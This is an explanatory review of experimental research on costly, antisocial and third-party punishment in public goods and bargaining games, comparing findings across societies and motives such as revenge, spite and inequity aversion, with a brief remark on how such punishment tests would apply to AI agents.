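# Antisocial and third-party punishment as tests of negative reciprocity in people and AI agents

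## What does costly punishment measure?

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another player's payoff. Behavioural economists study it in laboratory experiments where anonymous players interact through computers for real money. A common setting is the public goods game, in which each member of a group keeps tokens or puts them in a shared pot that benefits everyone. Each player earns more by keeping tokens, but the group as a whole earns more when players contribute, as with taxes or teamwork. In this literature, a free rider is a player who contributes less than others but still shares in the benefits of their contributions.

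People pay to punish free riders, and economists usually read this as a sign of negative reciprocity, a willingness to pay to harm someone in response to harmful or unfair conduct. Fehr and Gächter (1998) report that in bargaining and trust games, a large fraction of players paid to reward kind acts and to punish hostile ones. The players were anonymous, and in some of the experiments even the experimenter could not see who had chosen what. But some players also pay to punish people who contributed generously, which negative reciprocity does not obviously explain. Experimenters can usually see who paid, how much and against whom, but they have to infer why, and how reliably they can do that depends on the design of the experiment.

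### The game in numbers

Take four players with 20 tokens each. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, the contributor included. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used exactly this version with 1,120 students in 16 places around the world. A player's earnings before any punishment are:

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions)

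A player who contributes one token gets 0.4 back, a loss of 0.6, while the group of four receives 1.6 in total. A player who cares only about money therefore contributes nothing, whatever the other three do, and four such players end up with less than four contributors would.

| Contributions | Free rider earns | Each contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | – | 32 | 128 |
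| Nobody gives anything | 20 | – | 80 |
| Three give 20, one gives 0 | 44 | 24 | 116 |

The last row is the most important. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, a study of 182 young men at a German university, works through the same case. By keeping 20 tokens, the free rider ends up with 44 instead of 32, a gain of 12, while each of the others loses 8.

In a second stage, players see what each of the others contributed and may punish any of them by assigning between 0 and 10 deduction points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Many experimenters use this one-to-three ratio, and *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* cites earlier work in which it was enough to raise cooperation.

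Four points remove the 12 tokens that the free rider gained, so the contributors must assign more than four between them to make free riding a losing choice. Suppose each contributor assigns two. The free rider loses 18 tokens and finishes with 26, six fewer than full cooperation would have paid. The contributors finish with 22 each. Everyone is worse off in that round than without punishment, and the group total falls from 116 to 92. Only better behaviour in later rounds can make up the loss.

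Each contributor would also rather have the other two pay for the punishment. Economists who assume purely selfish players therefore predict no punishment at all. In the last round, a player gains nothing by paying for a punishment point, so nobody buys one. Everyone can foresee this, so the threat of punishment is empty in the round before as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so nobody ever punishes or contributes.

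### What Fehr and Gächter found

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested that prediction on 112 students in Zurich. The group size, endowment and return were the same as in the example above, but the price of punishment was different. Each point removed 10 percent of the target's first-stage earnings, and the punisher's total cost rose from 1 token for one point to 4 for three and 30 for ten. Three points would be enough to make free riding unprofitable for a lone free rider with 44 tokens, since they would leave 30.8, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing.

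Every participant played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and the order varied between sessions. In the "Partner" sessions, the same four people stayed together. In the "Stranger" sessions, the computer reshuffled the 24 participants into new groups every round, and the chance of meeting the same three people in the next round was below 0.05 percent. Even Partners could not build a reputation, because the screen listed the others' contributions in a new random order every round.

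| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

These effects are very large for a laboratory game. In the final round with punishment, 82.5 percent of the Partners gave all 20 tokens, while in the final round without it, 53 percent of the same people gave nothing. Contributions jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped in the first round after they removed it, so players seem to have expected punishment before they had received any.

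Contributions commonly fall over time when players can't punish each other. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute this decline to imperfect conditional cooperation. Many people will contribute if others do, but want to give a little less than the others. A cooperator who resents this can respond only by giving less, which also hurts other cooperators. Deduction points let the cooperator punish specific players instead.

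Cooperators targeted low contributors fairly accurately. Among Partners, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. Each further token of shortfall brought about 0.4 more points among Partners and 0.24 among Strangers. Players who gave more than the average received far fewer points, and how much more they gave made no significant difference. Punishment also changed behaviour. Strangers who were punished after giving less than their full endowment gave more in the next round in 78 percent of cases, by 3.8 tokens on average. By then they were almost always grouped with different people, so the players who benefited were usually not the ones who had paid to punish.

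Participants in the Stranger sessions had a small chance of meeting again, so a sceptic could still suspect that they punished in the hope of benefiting later. In the first, longer version of *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, a working paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) addressed this by adding two "Perfect Stranger" sessions, in which each of 24 people met every other exactly once and knew it. Compared with the Stranger sessions, contributions did not differ significantly and participants punished shortfalls as heavily. They also kept punishing in the final round, when it could no longer affect anyone's later contributions.

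In 2002 Fehr and Gächter published another experiment, this time with punishment at a fixed price of one unit for every three deducted from the punished player. According to Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook figure with their data, cooperation rose from round to round when players could punish and fell when they could not. Groups again changed every round. Fehr and Gächter called the behaviour "altruistic punishment". As Elster (2005) explains, A punishes B for defecting, and B then behaves more cooperatively in a later game with someone else. The term can mislead because "altruistic" refers only to who benefits, and A may not have had that benefit in mind or felt any kindness.

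The main pattern has held up elsewhere. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, 83 of the 116 participants who could punish did so at least once. Players who contributed more than their co-players' average spent 1.17 money units a round on punishment, while below-average contributors still spent 0.47.

### One payment, several possible motives

Suppose A pays 2 tokens and D loses 6. Calling this punishment is an interpretation, and several explanations of A's choice fit these numbers. The instructions participants read usually don't use the word "punishment". Fehr and Gächter let participants "assign points", and other experimenters describe the act as reducing a group member's payoff.

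D may have kept all 20 tokens, which left A 8 tokens worse off, and A may be punishing D in response. This is negative reciprocity, and A could have several motives for it. A may want revenge, which means wanting, as an end in itself, to harm someone believed to have done one wrong. Or A may be enforcing a norm, punishing D for breaking a rule that A thinks group members should follow, regardless of A's own loss. The rule may be a bad one, as the title of the peer-punishment study indicates. A may also be trying to deter D from keeping so much next time. Spite is different from all of these because it means wanting another to be worse off as an end in itself, even without provocation.

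Some players may also punish simply to come out ahead of the target. Each punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target, so the punisher gains 2 tokens relative to the target, whether the target is a full contributor or a free rider.

The Zurich experiments narrow down what costly punishment measures, though less than their fame suggests. Punishment among Perfect Strangers, and in the last round, is hard to explain as deterrence for the punisher's own profit, but it could still be meant to protect the people the free rider meets next. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, which reviews these and similar experiments, notes that people frequently punish defectors even when others cannot immediately observe it. Punishment that goes unnoticed until the game is over cannot teach anyone much during it, so protecting others is less likely to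 be the whole explanation.

In the 2000 experiment, the fact that players mostly punished low contributors is weaker evidence against plain spite than it seems, because someone who wanted to destroy as much as possible per token would also have picked free riders. Each point removed ten percent of the target's tokens, so a first point took 4.4 tokens from a lone free rider with 44 but only 2.4 from a contributor with 24. This difference disappears when each token spent removes a fixed number of tokens, and in at least some places players still punish low contributors more. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, Boston students spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing a player who had given 11 to 20 tokens less than they had, against 0.96 when the gap was 1 to 10.

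Fehr and Gächter argued that anger motivates punishment. They asked 33 people who had not played to imagine meeting a group member who had given 2 tokens while the rest gave between 14 and 18. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of anger and annoyance was 5.7, compared with 3.8 when the rest had given only 3 to 7. So anger rose with the gap between the free rider's contribution and the others'. The result favours emotion over calculation as an explanation for punishment, though the encounter was hypothetical. It doesn't show whether people punish for revenge or to defend a norm, because anger is equally consistent with both.

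### Who punishes whom

Part of the difficulty is that, in this game, everyone who can punish inside the group is also a victim, because every token a free rider withholds costs each of the other members 0.4. Second-party punishment, meaning punishment by someone the act harmed, therefore always mixes a private grievance with any concern for the rule. Third-party punishment comes from a bystander whose payoff the act did not affect, so the punisher has no loss to avenge.

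Bystanders can still have interests of their own. In the first experiment of *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, with 950 participants, one player received $20 and either kept it or split it equally with a second, while a third could take $5 or $10 from the first. Some of the first players learned that the third would receive a bonus for punishing. The study reports that profitable punishment destabilised cooperation. A bystander who earns money by punishing has given up nothing, so we cannot infer their motive from a willingness to pay.

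What costly punishment measures depends as much on who is punished as on who punishes. Herrmann and colleagues define antisocial punishment as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did. They found that in some of their 16 student populations, people punished such players as harshly as they punished free riders. In *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, Rand and Nowak use the term more narrowly, for punishment of cooperators by non-cooperators.

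The two definitions classify some acts differently. If one full contributor deducts points from another, the act is antisocial by the broad definition but not by the narrow one. If the contributions are 5, 8, 20 and 20 tokens and the player who gave 5 punishes the one who gave 8, that is also antisocial, because 8 is more than 5. But the target gave 7 tokens less than the other three players' average, so the same deduction would count as punishment of a free rider in Fehr and Gächter's analysis, which compares each player with that average. The broad definition applies from here on.

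Crossing the target with the punisher gives four cases:

| | Punisher belongs to the group | Punisher is a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| **Target is a free rider** | Second-party punishment. The punisher lost up to 8 tokens through the target. Negative reciprocity, revenge, norm enforcement and deterrence all fit. | Third-party punishment. The punisher lost nothing. Norm enforcement fits better, and so does deterrence for the sake of others. |
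| **Target is a cooperator** | Antisocial punishment. The punisher gained up to 8 tokens through the target. Revenge for earlier deductions, rivalry, spite and error are candidates. | Antisocial punishment from outside. The punisher neither lost nor gained. Spite, error and an unusual idea of the norm are what remains. |

In the lower left cell, the punisher is a "victim" only in the sense that they have a stake in the game or that the target deducted from them in an earlier round, because a cooperator's contribution harms nobody. In the lower right cell, a bystander who contributes nothing can't serve as a comparison for the target's contribution, so the experimenter has to set some other standard, such as the group average. The Zurich results belong almost entirely to the upper left cell, where the most motives overlap.

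The same distinctions apply to AI agents that share resources or divide work with one another. An agent that never punishes can end up with 24 tokens every round while its partner gets 44. An agent that punishes contributors, or answers every deduction with a bigger one, can start a conflict in a group that was cooperating. A test that counts only deduction points would give the same score to an agent that punishes free riders and one that punishes contributors if each spent 5 tokens a round on those points.

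## How often do people punish cooperators, and where?

Group members rarely punished cooperators in Fehr and Gächter's Zurich experiments. Most early experiments on costly punishment took place in similar settings, at universities in Western Europe and the United States. To test whether people elsewhere would punish the same targets, Herrmann and colleagues compared student pools in 16 cities. They found antisocial punishment in all 16, but cooperators received unusually little of it in the kinds of places where most earlier experiments had taken place.

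Students in every pool played the four-person game in fixed groups, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. They were of similar age and social class and usually didn't know each other, which makes it harder to attribute differences between cities to who took part. Players never learned who had punished them.

The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens, ordered from the pool with the least antisocial punishment to the pool with the most.

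| Student pool | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
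| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

Antisocial punishment differed significantly between participant pools (p < 0.001). Differences in the punishment of free riders were borderline significant (p = 0.059).

### What it did to cooperation

Without punishment, the pools at the bottom of the table did not always cooperate less than those at the top. Students in Muscat gave slightly more than students in Boston, and students in Melbourne gave the least of all. The large gaps appeared when players could punish, with contributions ranging from 29 percent of the endowment in Athens to 90 percent in Boston. The punishment option raised contributions by more than five tokens in all eight pools in the upper half of the table, but only in Seoul in the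 lower half. Herrmann and colleagues found at least a weakly significant increase in 11 pools and no significant change in the other five.

Pools with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower average contributions. The rank correlation across the 16 pools was −0.90, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other.

Punishment also raised free riders' contributions less where antisocial punishment was common. For each pool, Herrmann and colleagues estimated how much below-average contributors raised their next contribution for each punishment point they received. The correlation between this estimate and the pool's level of antisocial punishment was −0.87. One explanation is that free riders have little reason to give more if people who give more get punished too. Another is that students in some places felt less ashamed when others punished them for giving little.

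Fu and Putterman found the same pattern when they reanalysed the data in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*. Low contributors tend to move towards the group average anyway, so they controlled for each player's position in the group. In the eight least antisocial pools, each punishment point a below-average contributor received was associated with a rise of 0.93 tokens in that player's next contribution. In the eight most antisocial pools, the rise was only 0.33 tokens. Players in those pools who received a point despite giving at least the average cut their next contribution by 0.24 tokens. In the less antisocial pools, the drop was about half as large and not significant.

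With only 16 pools, a correlation of −0.90 could reflect some other difference between the cities. But the link also holds between groups in the same city. Herrmann and colleagues compared 273 groups, controlling for the pool, each group's first-round contributions and its punishment of free riders. Each extra point of antisocial punishment in the group average was associated with contributions 1.26 tokens lower over the remaining nine rounds. Without the control for the pool, contributions were 2.25 tokens lower, so differences between pools account for a good part, but not all, of the association.

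It is less clear which of the two causes the other. Pools that later spent more on antisocial punishment had already contributed less in the first round with punishment, before anyone had punished anyone (correlation −0.78). Perhaps these students expected antisocial punishment from the start, or perhaps they felt less strongly that everyone ought to contribute, which affected both how much they gave and whom they punished.

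### How many of the targets were cooperators?

*Who punishes?* (Andrews, 2024) used the same data to test whether people who contribute more, in absolute terms, receive more punishment. It found no city where they did. Each extra token a person contributed generally reduced the punishment they received by 0.05 to 0.10 tokens, but in Riyadh and Muscat there was no significant relationship.

Andrews's *Online Appendix* also lists how often players punished, by what the punisher and the target had given. These are the rates for all cities together:

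| | Target gave 0 | Target gave 1–9 | Target gave 10–19 | Target gave 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Punisher gave 0** | 32% | 27% | 21% | 15% |
| **Punisher gave 1–9** | 52% | 24% | 29% | 30% |
| **Punisher gave 10–19** | 68% | 55% | 17% | 13% |
| **Punisher gave 20** | 64% | 56% | 40% | 3% |

Players punished someone who had given nothing about 50 percent of the time and someone who had given everything about 6 percent of the time, with each rate weighted by the number of decisions behind it. Players who had given a little punished full contributors most often, at twice the rate of players who had given nothing.

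Full contributors rarely punished each other, but there were so many pairs of them that these cases make up roughly two in five of all the punishments full contributors received. The broad definition counts all these cases as antisocial, though it's hard to see a player who gives 20 tokens as a free rider punishing more generous players.

The definition causes a bigger problem at the other end of the scale, because it also counts punishment between two players who gave nothing as antisocial, though no cooperator is involved. Multiplying out Andrews's averages gives about 390 tokens spent by students in Athens and Istanbul on punishment between players who had both given nothing, and only about 70 on punishing full contributors. For Riyadh and Muscat, the corresponding totals are about 145 and 490. So although Athens and Muscat are next to each other at the bottom of the ranking, their students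 punished rather different people. A lot of the antisocial punishment in Athens and Istanbul was between free riders, while much of it in Riyadh and Muscat fell on full contributors, and almost half of that came from other full contributors. Full contributors in Riyadh and Muscat punished each other in 33 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 4 percent elsewhere, but the 33 percent figure comes from only 94 decisions, which is too few to support a theory of Gulf societies.

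One remedy is to compare the target with the group average, as Fehr and Gächter did. Fu and Putterman call punishing someone at or above the average "perverse". This definition barely changes the ranking of the 16 pools, and the shares of antisocial and perverse punishment had a correlation of 0.93 across them. The group average also predicted people's reactions to punishment slightly better, which makes sense because they could see the average but not who had punished them.

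Opportunity also explains part of the difference between pools. Punishing a below-average contributor is antisocial only if the punisher gave no more than the target. Fu and Putterman found that such pairings were about twice as common in the more antisocial half of the pools. But players there also punished in a larger share of these pairings, 28.5 percent compared with 16.5 percent in the other half.

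Andrews's figures also qualify the claim that free riders are treated the same everywhere. In every cultural group except the Arabic-speaking one, full contributors spent an average of 3.0 to 4.2 tokens punishing someone who had given nothing. In the Arabic-speaking group, they spent 1.8. Punishment of free riders was similar in most of the pools, but a p-value of 0.059 is not good evidence that it was the same in all 16.

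### Were they taking revenge?

Herrmann and colleagues suspected that many antisocial punishers were retaliating. They tested whether players who received more punishment in one round handed out more antisocial punishment in the next, controlling for what both the punisher and the target had contributed. The effect was highly significant across all pools combined. When the pools were analyzed separately, seven showed the effect at the 1 percent level and two more showed it weakly. The estimate was positive but not significant in another six, and negative and not significant in one.

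Players didn't know who had punished them, so anyone who wanted revenge had to guess. According to Fu and Putterman, a low contributor who blamed someone more generous would have been right about 90 percent of the time in the highly cooperative pools and about 75 percent of the time in the others. Free riders could therefore usually retaliate against the right people by punishing cooperators.

The estimate is consistent with revenge but doesn't prove it. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and members of a quarrelsome group will both receive and hand out a lot of punishment, even if nobody is retaliating against anyone in particular. A player who punishes indiscriminately in every round would also produce some of the correlation if the others punish them back. And in seven of the 16 pools, including the one with a negative estimate, the effect wasn't significant. Revenge probably accounts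 for some of the antisocial punishment in most places, but we can't tell how much from these data.

### Civic norms and the rule of law

Students in Samara punished cooperators more than students in Nottingham did. To explain such differences, Herrmann and colleagues looked at two features of the students' societies. The first was norms of civic cooperation, which they took from the World Values Survey, a set of national opinion surveys. Residents rated how justifiable it is to evade taxes, claim benefits fraudulently or dodge fares on public transport, which are all forms of free riding. The second was the rule of law, an index of how far people trust and obey a country's rules, courts and police. The idea is that people disapprove of private revenge where they can rely on the courts.

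Weak civic norms and a weak rule of law each predicted harsher antisocial punishment, even with both measures in the same regression. Punishment of free riders was heavier where civic norms were strong, but it was not significantly related to the rule of law.

This result is weaker than it looks because the scores for civic norms and the rule of law are national, so every student in Boston has the same two scores. The regression for antisocial punishment with both measures has 19,850 observations, and Herrmann and colleagues adjusted the standard errors for the fact that group members influence one another. But the sample for testing whether national norms matter is really 15 countries, since Zurich and St. Gallen are both in Switzerland. With so few countries, almost anything that separates Boston and Copenhagen from Athens and Riyadh will correlate with antisocial punishment. Herrmann and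 colleagues found significant relationships with a variety of other social indicators, including a measure of individualism. They connect that relationship to the possibility that people in collectivist societies are quicker to see strangers in a laboratory as outsiders. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* similarly suggests that people are less likely to punish cooperators whom they consider part of their in-group.

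Another limitation is that the survey scores describe the average resident of a country, while the players were undergraduates from fairly well-off families in one city. The students had plausibly absorbed the norms around them, but the regression relies on this assumption without testing it. The two Swiss pools at least had very similar contributions, at 16.2 and 16.7 tokens when punishment was possible and 9.3 and 10.1 when it was not.

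### Trust as a rival explanation

*Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) pooled 83 comparisons of public goods games with and without punishment, covering 7,361 participants in 18 societies. On average, punishment raised contributions by 0.77 standard deviations. Some studies with small or null effects seemed to be missing, probably because researchers are less likely to publish them. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.57.

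Balliet and Van Lange mainly wanted to know whether punishment works better where people trust each other. They measured trust with the survey question of whether most people can be trusted, and found that punishment raised cooperation more in high-trust societies. The relationship held after controlling for national wealth, democracy, civic norms and the design of the experiments, although trust alone explained only 11 percent of the variation in effects. The finding fits the argument that people in high-trust societies may be readier to see punishment as a defence of the common good, and to feel guilty instead of angry. One could also have expected the opposite, because people in low-trust societies may need the threat of punishment before they expect anyone to contribute.

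The meta-analysis doesn't independently replicate Herrmann and colleagues' results, because for ten of the 18 countries it has only their data. Many of the additional studies come from the United States, Britain and Switzerland, where there was little doubt that punishment could work. Russia has several other studies, and its average effect was close to zero (0.03), but most of those studies used one-shot games, which have no later rounds for punishment to influence. Among the Samara students, who played ten rounds, the effect was 0.39.

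Some countries fit the theories badly. Saudi Arabia has the third-highest trust score of the 18, yet punishment slightly lowered contributions in Riyadh. Turkey has the strongest civic norms in Balliet and Van Lange's table, but Istanbul is in the more antisocial half of Herrmann and colleagues' ranking. With so few countries, these two exceptions weaken the evidence for a statistical tendency, though they don't refute it. The meta-analysis also measures only how punishment affected contributions, so it can't show whether people in low-trust societies punish cooperators or just react badly when cooperators punish them.

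### Beyond university students

*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reports bargaining and bystander experiments with 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents. The populations included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, city dwellers in Accra and people in Missouri, with a sample of American students for comparison. The sum at stake was a day's local wage.

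In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money. The second player decides in advance which offers to reject, and if the actual offer is among them, both get nothing. A second player who rejects a low offer therefore pays to punish the person who shortchanged them. Overall, 56.5 percent of second players rejected an offer of 10 percent. The rate was below 15 percent in five of the populations and above 60 percent in four.

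In the other game, a bystander watches one player divide the stake with a second, who has no say. The bystander has a separate sum equal to half the stake and can pay a fifth of it to punish the divider. If the stake is $100 and the divider gives away $10, a bystander who punishes drops from $50 to $40 and cuts the divider from $90 to $60, while the second player still has $10. About two-thirds of bystanders were willing to pay when the divider gave nothing. The share ranged from around 28 percent among the Hadza and among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, to over 90 percent among the Gusii and Maragoli, who farm in Kenya.

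In all 15 populations, people punished more as the division became less equal. The amount of punishment varied greatly between populations, and age, sex, education, income and wealth explained little of that variation. Willingness to pay to punish selfishness evidently differs between societies, even though Herrmann and colleagues' students, who came from similar backgrounds, punished free riders to roughly the same degree in most cities.

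Populations whose bystanders punished more also gave more in a dictator game, where one player decides how much to give and nobody can respond. After adjusting for sample size and continent, populations whose bystanders demanded offers 10 percentage points higher gave about 3 points more. Henrich and colleagues see this as a sign that punishment and generosity evolved together, culturally and genetically. The correlation fits that account, but it rests on 14 populations, and a third factor could have produced both. According to Balliet and Van Lange, later work by Henrich, Ensminger and others, published in 2010, found that people in small-scale societies used punishment to sustain cooperation more often where markets were stronger or more people followed a world religion. Balliet and Van Lange looked for similar effects in their own 18 large societies, using market competitiveness and religious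 attendance, and found neither.

Henrich and colleagues' bargaining results also include something close to antisocial punishment. In six of the 14 non-student populations, people became more likely to reject offers as the amount rose above half the stake, and in two populations about half or more of the players rejected an offer of the entire stake. The researchers argue that confusion is an unlikely explanation, because every player had to answer test questions correctly before taking part.

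These refusals are in one way stranger than anything the students did, because neither greed nor a wish to come out ahead can explain them. A student who punishes a cooperator at least gains ground on the target. Someone who turns down 80 percent of a day's wage loses four times as much as the person who offered it, and gives up a large lead. Turning down the whole wage doesn't even reduce what the other player earns, since that player was keeping nothing.

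## Why would anyone punish a cooperator?

Some people in Henrich and colleagues' experiments turned down offers of more than half the stake. They may not have wanted to be in someone's debt. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) note in *Homo homini lupus*, a review of research on antisocial punishment, that these refusals came mostly from gift-giving cultures, where accepting a large gift can put the recipient in a subordinate position.

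Debt is a poor explanation for punishing cooperators in the public goods game, where players are anonymous and can't refuse their share of the pot. Researchers have suggested other explanations, from revenge to error. These differ in whom people would punish, when in the game they would do it and how much they would pay.

### Revenge, afterwards or in advance

Vengeful players punish only after they have lost tokens, and they target whoever they think punished them. Their goal is to harm that person, so they may pay to punish even when each token they spend removes very little. When punishment is anonymous, a free rider's best guess at who punished them is usually the most generous member of the group.

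In most of the 16 student pools, the results are consistent with revenge. But Sylwester and colleagues point out that a few of those students punished cooperators right after the first round of contributions, which revenge can't explain because nobody had been punished yet. They also describe a one-shot experiment by Gächter and Herrmann (2009). Russian participants punished above-average contributors more than Swiss participants did, even though the one-shot game gave them no earlier punishment to avenge.

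Players could also retaliate in advance. Herrmann and colleagues observe that cooperators are the people most likely to punish free riders, and a free rider who knows this can deduct points from them before they punish him. This won't save him any tokens in that round, because everyone assigns points at the same time. It might discourage the contributors from punishing him in later rounds, if they work out why they lost tokens, but it can't have that effect in the last round.

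In another experiment covered by the review, Ones and Putterman (2007) watched players for five rounds and then grouped similar players together without telling them. The antisocial punishers kept punishing cooperators even in the final rounds. Deterrence does not easily explain this, but a free rider who is simply angry at the people he expects to punish him has no reason to stop.

### Spite and inequity aversion

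A spiteful player puts a negative weight on what other people earn. If xᵢ is the player's own earnings and s is a positive number, we can write the player's utility as:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − s × (sum of the other players' earnings)

Spending one token to remove k tokens from someone changes the player's utility by −1 + s × k, where s is the weight the player puts on another person's loss. The player therefore punishes whenever s is greater than 1/k. If one token removes three, as is usual, s has to exceed one third. If it removes only one, s has to exceed 1, which means the player cares more about another person's loss than about an equal gain of their own. The formula doesn't include past punishment or the target's contribution.

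In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different function, inequity aversion, for people who dislike unequal earnings. With n players it is:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The sums run over all other players. The α term is the discomfort of earning less than others and the β term is the discomfort of earning more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at most α and lies between 0 and 1. An inequity-averse player wants people who are ahead to earn less and, if β is above zero, wants people who are behind to earn more.

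Suppose Anna gives 20 tokens, Ben and Carl give 10 each, and Dora gives nothing. The pot returns 16 tokens to each player, so Anna earns 16, Ben and Carl earn 26 each, and Dora earns 36. Ben is considering assigning one punishment point, which costs him 1 token and the target 3. The table shows how assigning the point would change his utility if he were spiteful (s = 0.5) or strongly inequity-averse (α = 3, β = 0.6).

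| Ben's target | Target's earnings | Spiteful Ben | Inequity-averse Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who gave 20 | 16 → 13 | +0.5 | −3.4 |
| Carl, who gave 10 | 26 → 23 | +0.5 | −2.2 |
| Dora, who gave 0 | 36 → 33 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

An inequity-averse Ben punishes only Dora, while a spiteful Ben is willing to punish any of the others, including Anna. In this game, higher contributors always earn less before punishment, so an inequity-averse player who looks only at the current round never pays to punish someone who gave as much or more. Inequity aversion can therefore explain why people punish free riders, but not why they punish cooperators.

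Wanting equal earnings may not even be the main reason for punishing selfish people. Sylwester and colleagues describe a test by Houser and Xiao (2010), in which one player divided money and the recipient could pay $1 to deduct as much as they liked from the divider. Two-thirds of those who punished took more than they needed to make earnings equal. They wanted either to end up ahead or to get revenge.

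Spite could explain why some players punish everyone. According to the review, more than half of the students in Muscat, Athens, Samara and Riyadh punished both free riders and cooperators at some point in the ten rounds. Some punished both in the same round, which happened in 11 percent of punishment opportunities in Muscat and 9 percent in Riyadh. Spite doesn't have to be common to cause trouble. In psychological tests where people choose how to split money, about 12 percent prefer the split that puts them furthest ahead of the other person.

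The evidence is mixed on whether people stop punishing cooperators when punishment is expensive. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) found that Swiss participants stopped when each token they spent removed only one from the target, as mild spite would predict. But in Egas and Riedl's 2008 experiment, 13 percent of punishment acts were antisocial even when the punisher lost three times as much as the target. If spite alone explained those acts, the punishers would have to weigh the target's loss more than three times as heavily as their own (s > 3), so anger or error seems more plausible.

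### Making others look bad

Do-gooder derogation means disliking or penalising people because their good conduct makes others look worse. If it explains why people punish cooperators, those who gave less should punish the most generous members of the group. This should also happen more often when someone is comparing group members.

The best-known evidence comes from Parks and Stone (2010), *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*. Psychology students could keep points or give them up for meal vouchers, and they believed that giving up points improved the group's chance of winning money. The other four group members were fictitious, according to WSU News, from Parks's university, Washington State. Most of them swapped one point for each voucher, but one often made uneven swaps, either giving up many points for few vouchers or taking many vouchers and giving up no points. As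 expected, most students didn't want to work with the greedy member again, but a majority also didn't want to work with the unselfish member again.

Two follow-up studies had the same result and ruled out the explanation that students rejected the unselfish member for seeming confused or unpredictable. In a fourth study, some students thought this person set an undesirable standard, and others thought the person was breaking a rule. Only the complaint about standards is do-gooder derogation. The students paid nothing to reject anyone, so the studies show that they disliked generous people but not that they would pay to harm them.

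In *Why hate the good guy* (2018), Pleasant and Barclay had groups of four play five rounds of a public goods game. The experimenters doubled every dollar in the pot, and players could spend $1 to take $3 from another player. In half of the groups, an observer watched each round and then picked one player as a partner for another game, in which that player could earn extra money. Players competing to be picked punished cooperators more than players in groups without an observer did. *You're Making Us Look Bad!*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of the experiment, adds that contributions rose over the five rounds in groups without an observer but not in groups with one.

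Pleasant and Barclay introduced the competition themselves, so their experiment is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between cities. They report that differences in contributions, punishment of free riders or confusion can't explain the result. A deduction can't change what the observer has already seen, so it helps the punisher's image only if the target gives less in later rounds. The check on punishment of free riders counts against the possibility that competition made players more spiteful in general, because spiteful players should have punished free riders more too.

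Do-gooder derogation can't explain why full contributors punished each other, as some did in Riyadh and Muscat.

### Punishing people for being unusual

Some of Parks and Stone's students saw the unselfish member as a rule breaker and objected, which suggests a norm of conformity. Someone enforcing this norm would punish anyone who gives far more or far less than most of the group. A member who gives 20 tokens would therefore risk punishment if everyone else gives 5, but not if everyone else also gives 20.

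Irwin and Horne, in *A normative explanation of antisocial punishment* (2013), tested this in a laboratory experiment on how descriptive norms, meaning what people in a group typically do, affect the punishment of unusually generous and unusually stingy members. The norms increased punishment of generous members but not of free riders, which supports only half of the prediction. Perhaps people think free riding is wrong whatever the others do, but object to generosity only when it's unusual.

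In an experiment by Masclet and colleagues (2003), also covered in the review, players who could express disapproval without affecting anyone's earnings reprimanded free riders but not cooperators. When players could deduct money, they punished both. This is hard to explain by either conformity or do-gooder derogation, because a player who wants generous people to give less should reprimand them too. Sylwester and colleagues conclude that antisocial punishers want to reduce the target's earnings, not change the target's behaviour.

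### Error, and free riders who want others to pay

Some players misunderstand the instructions or click on the wrong person. These mistakes should be spread fairly evenly over targets, become rarer with practice and depend little on who is watching. They probably account for some first-round cases, but they don't explain why competition for a partner increased antisocial punishment in particular.

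Participants may also punish because the experiment gives them little else to do. Sylwester and colleagues raise this possibility and cite an experiment in which players could pay to reward or punish each other. Punishment almost disappeared while rewards remained common.

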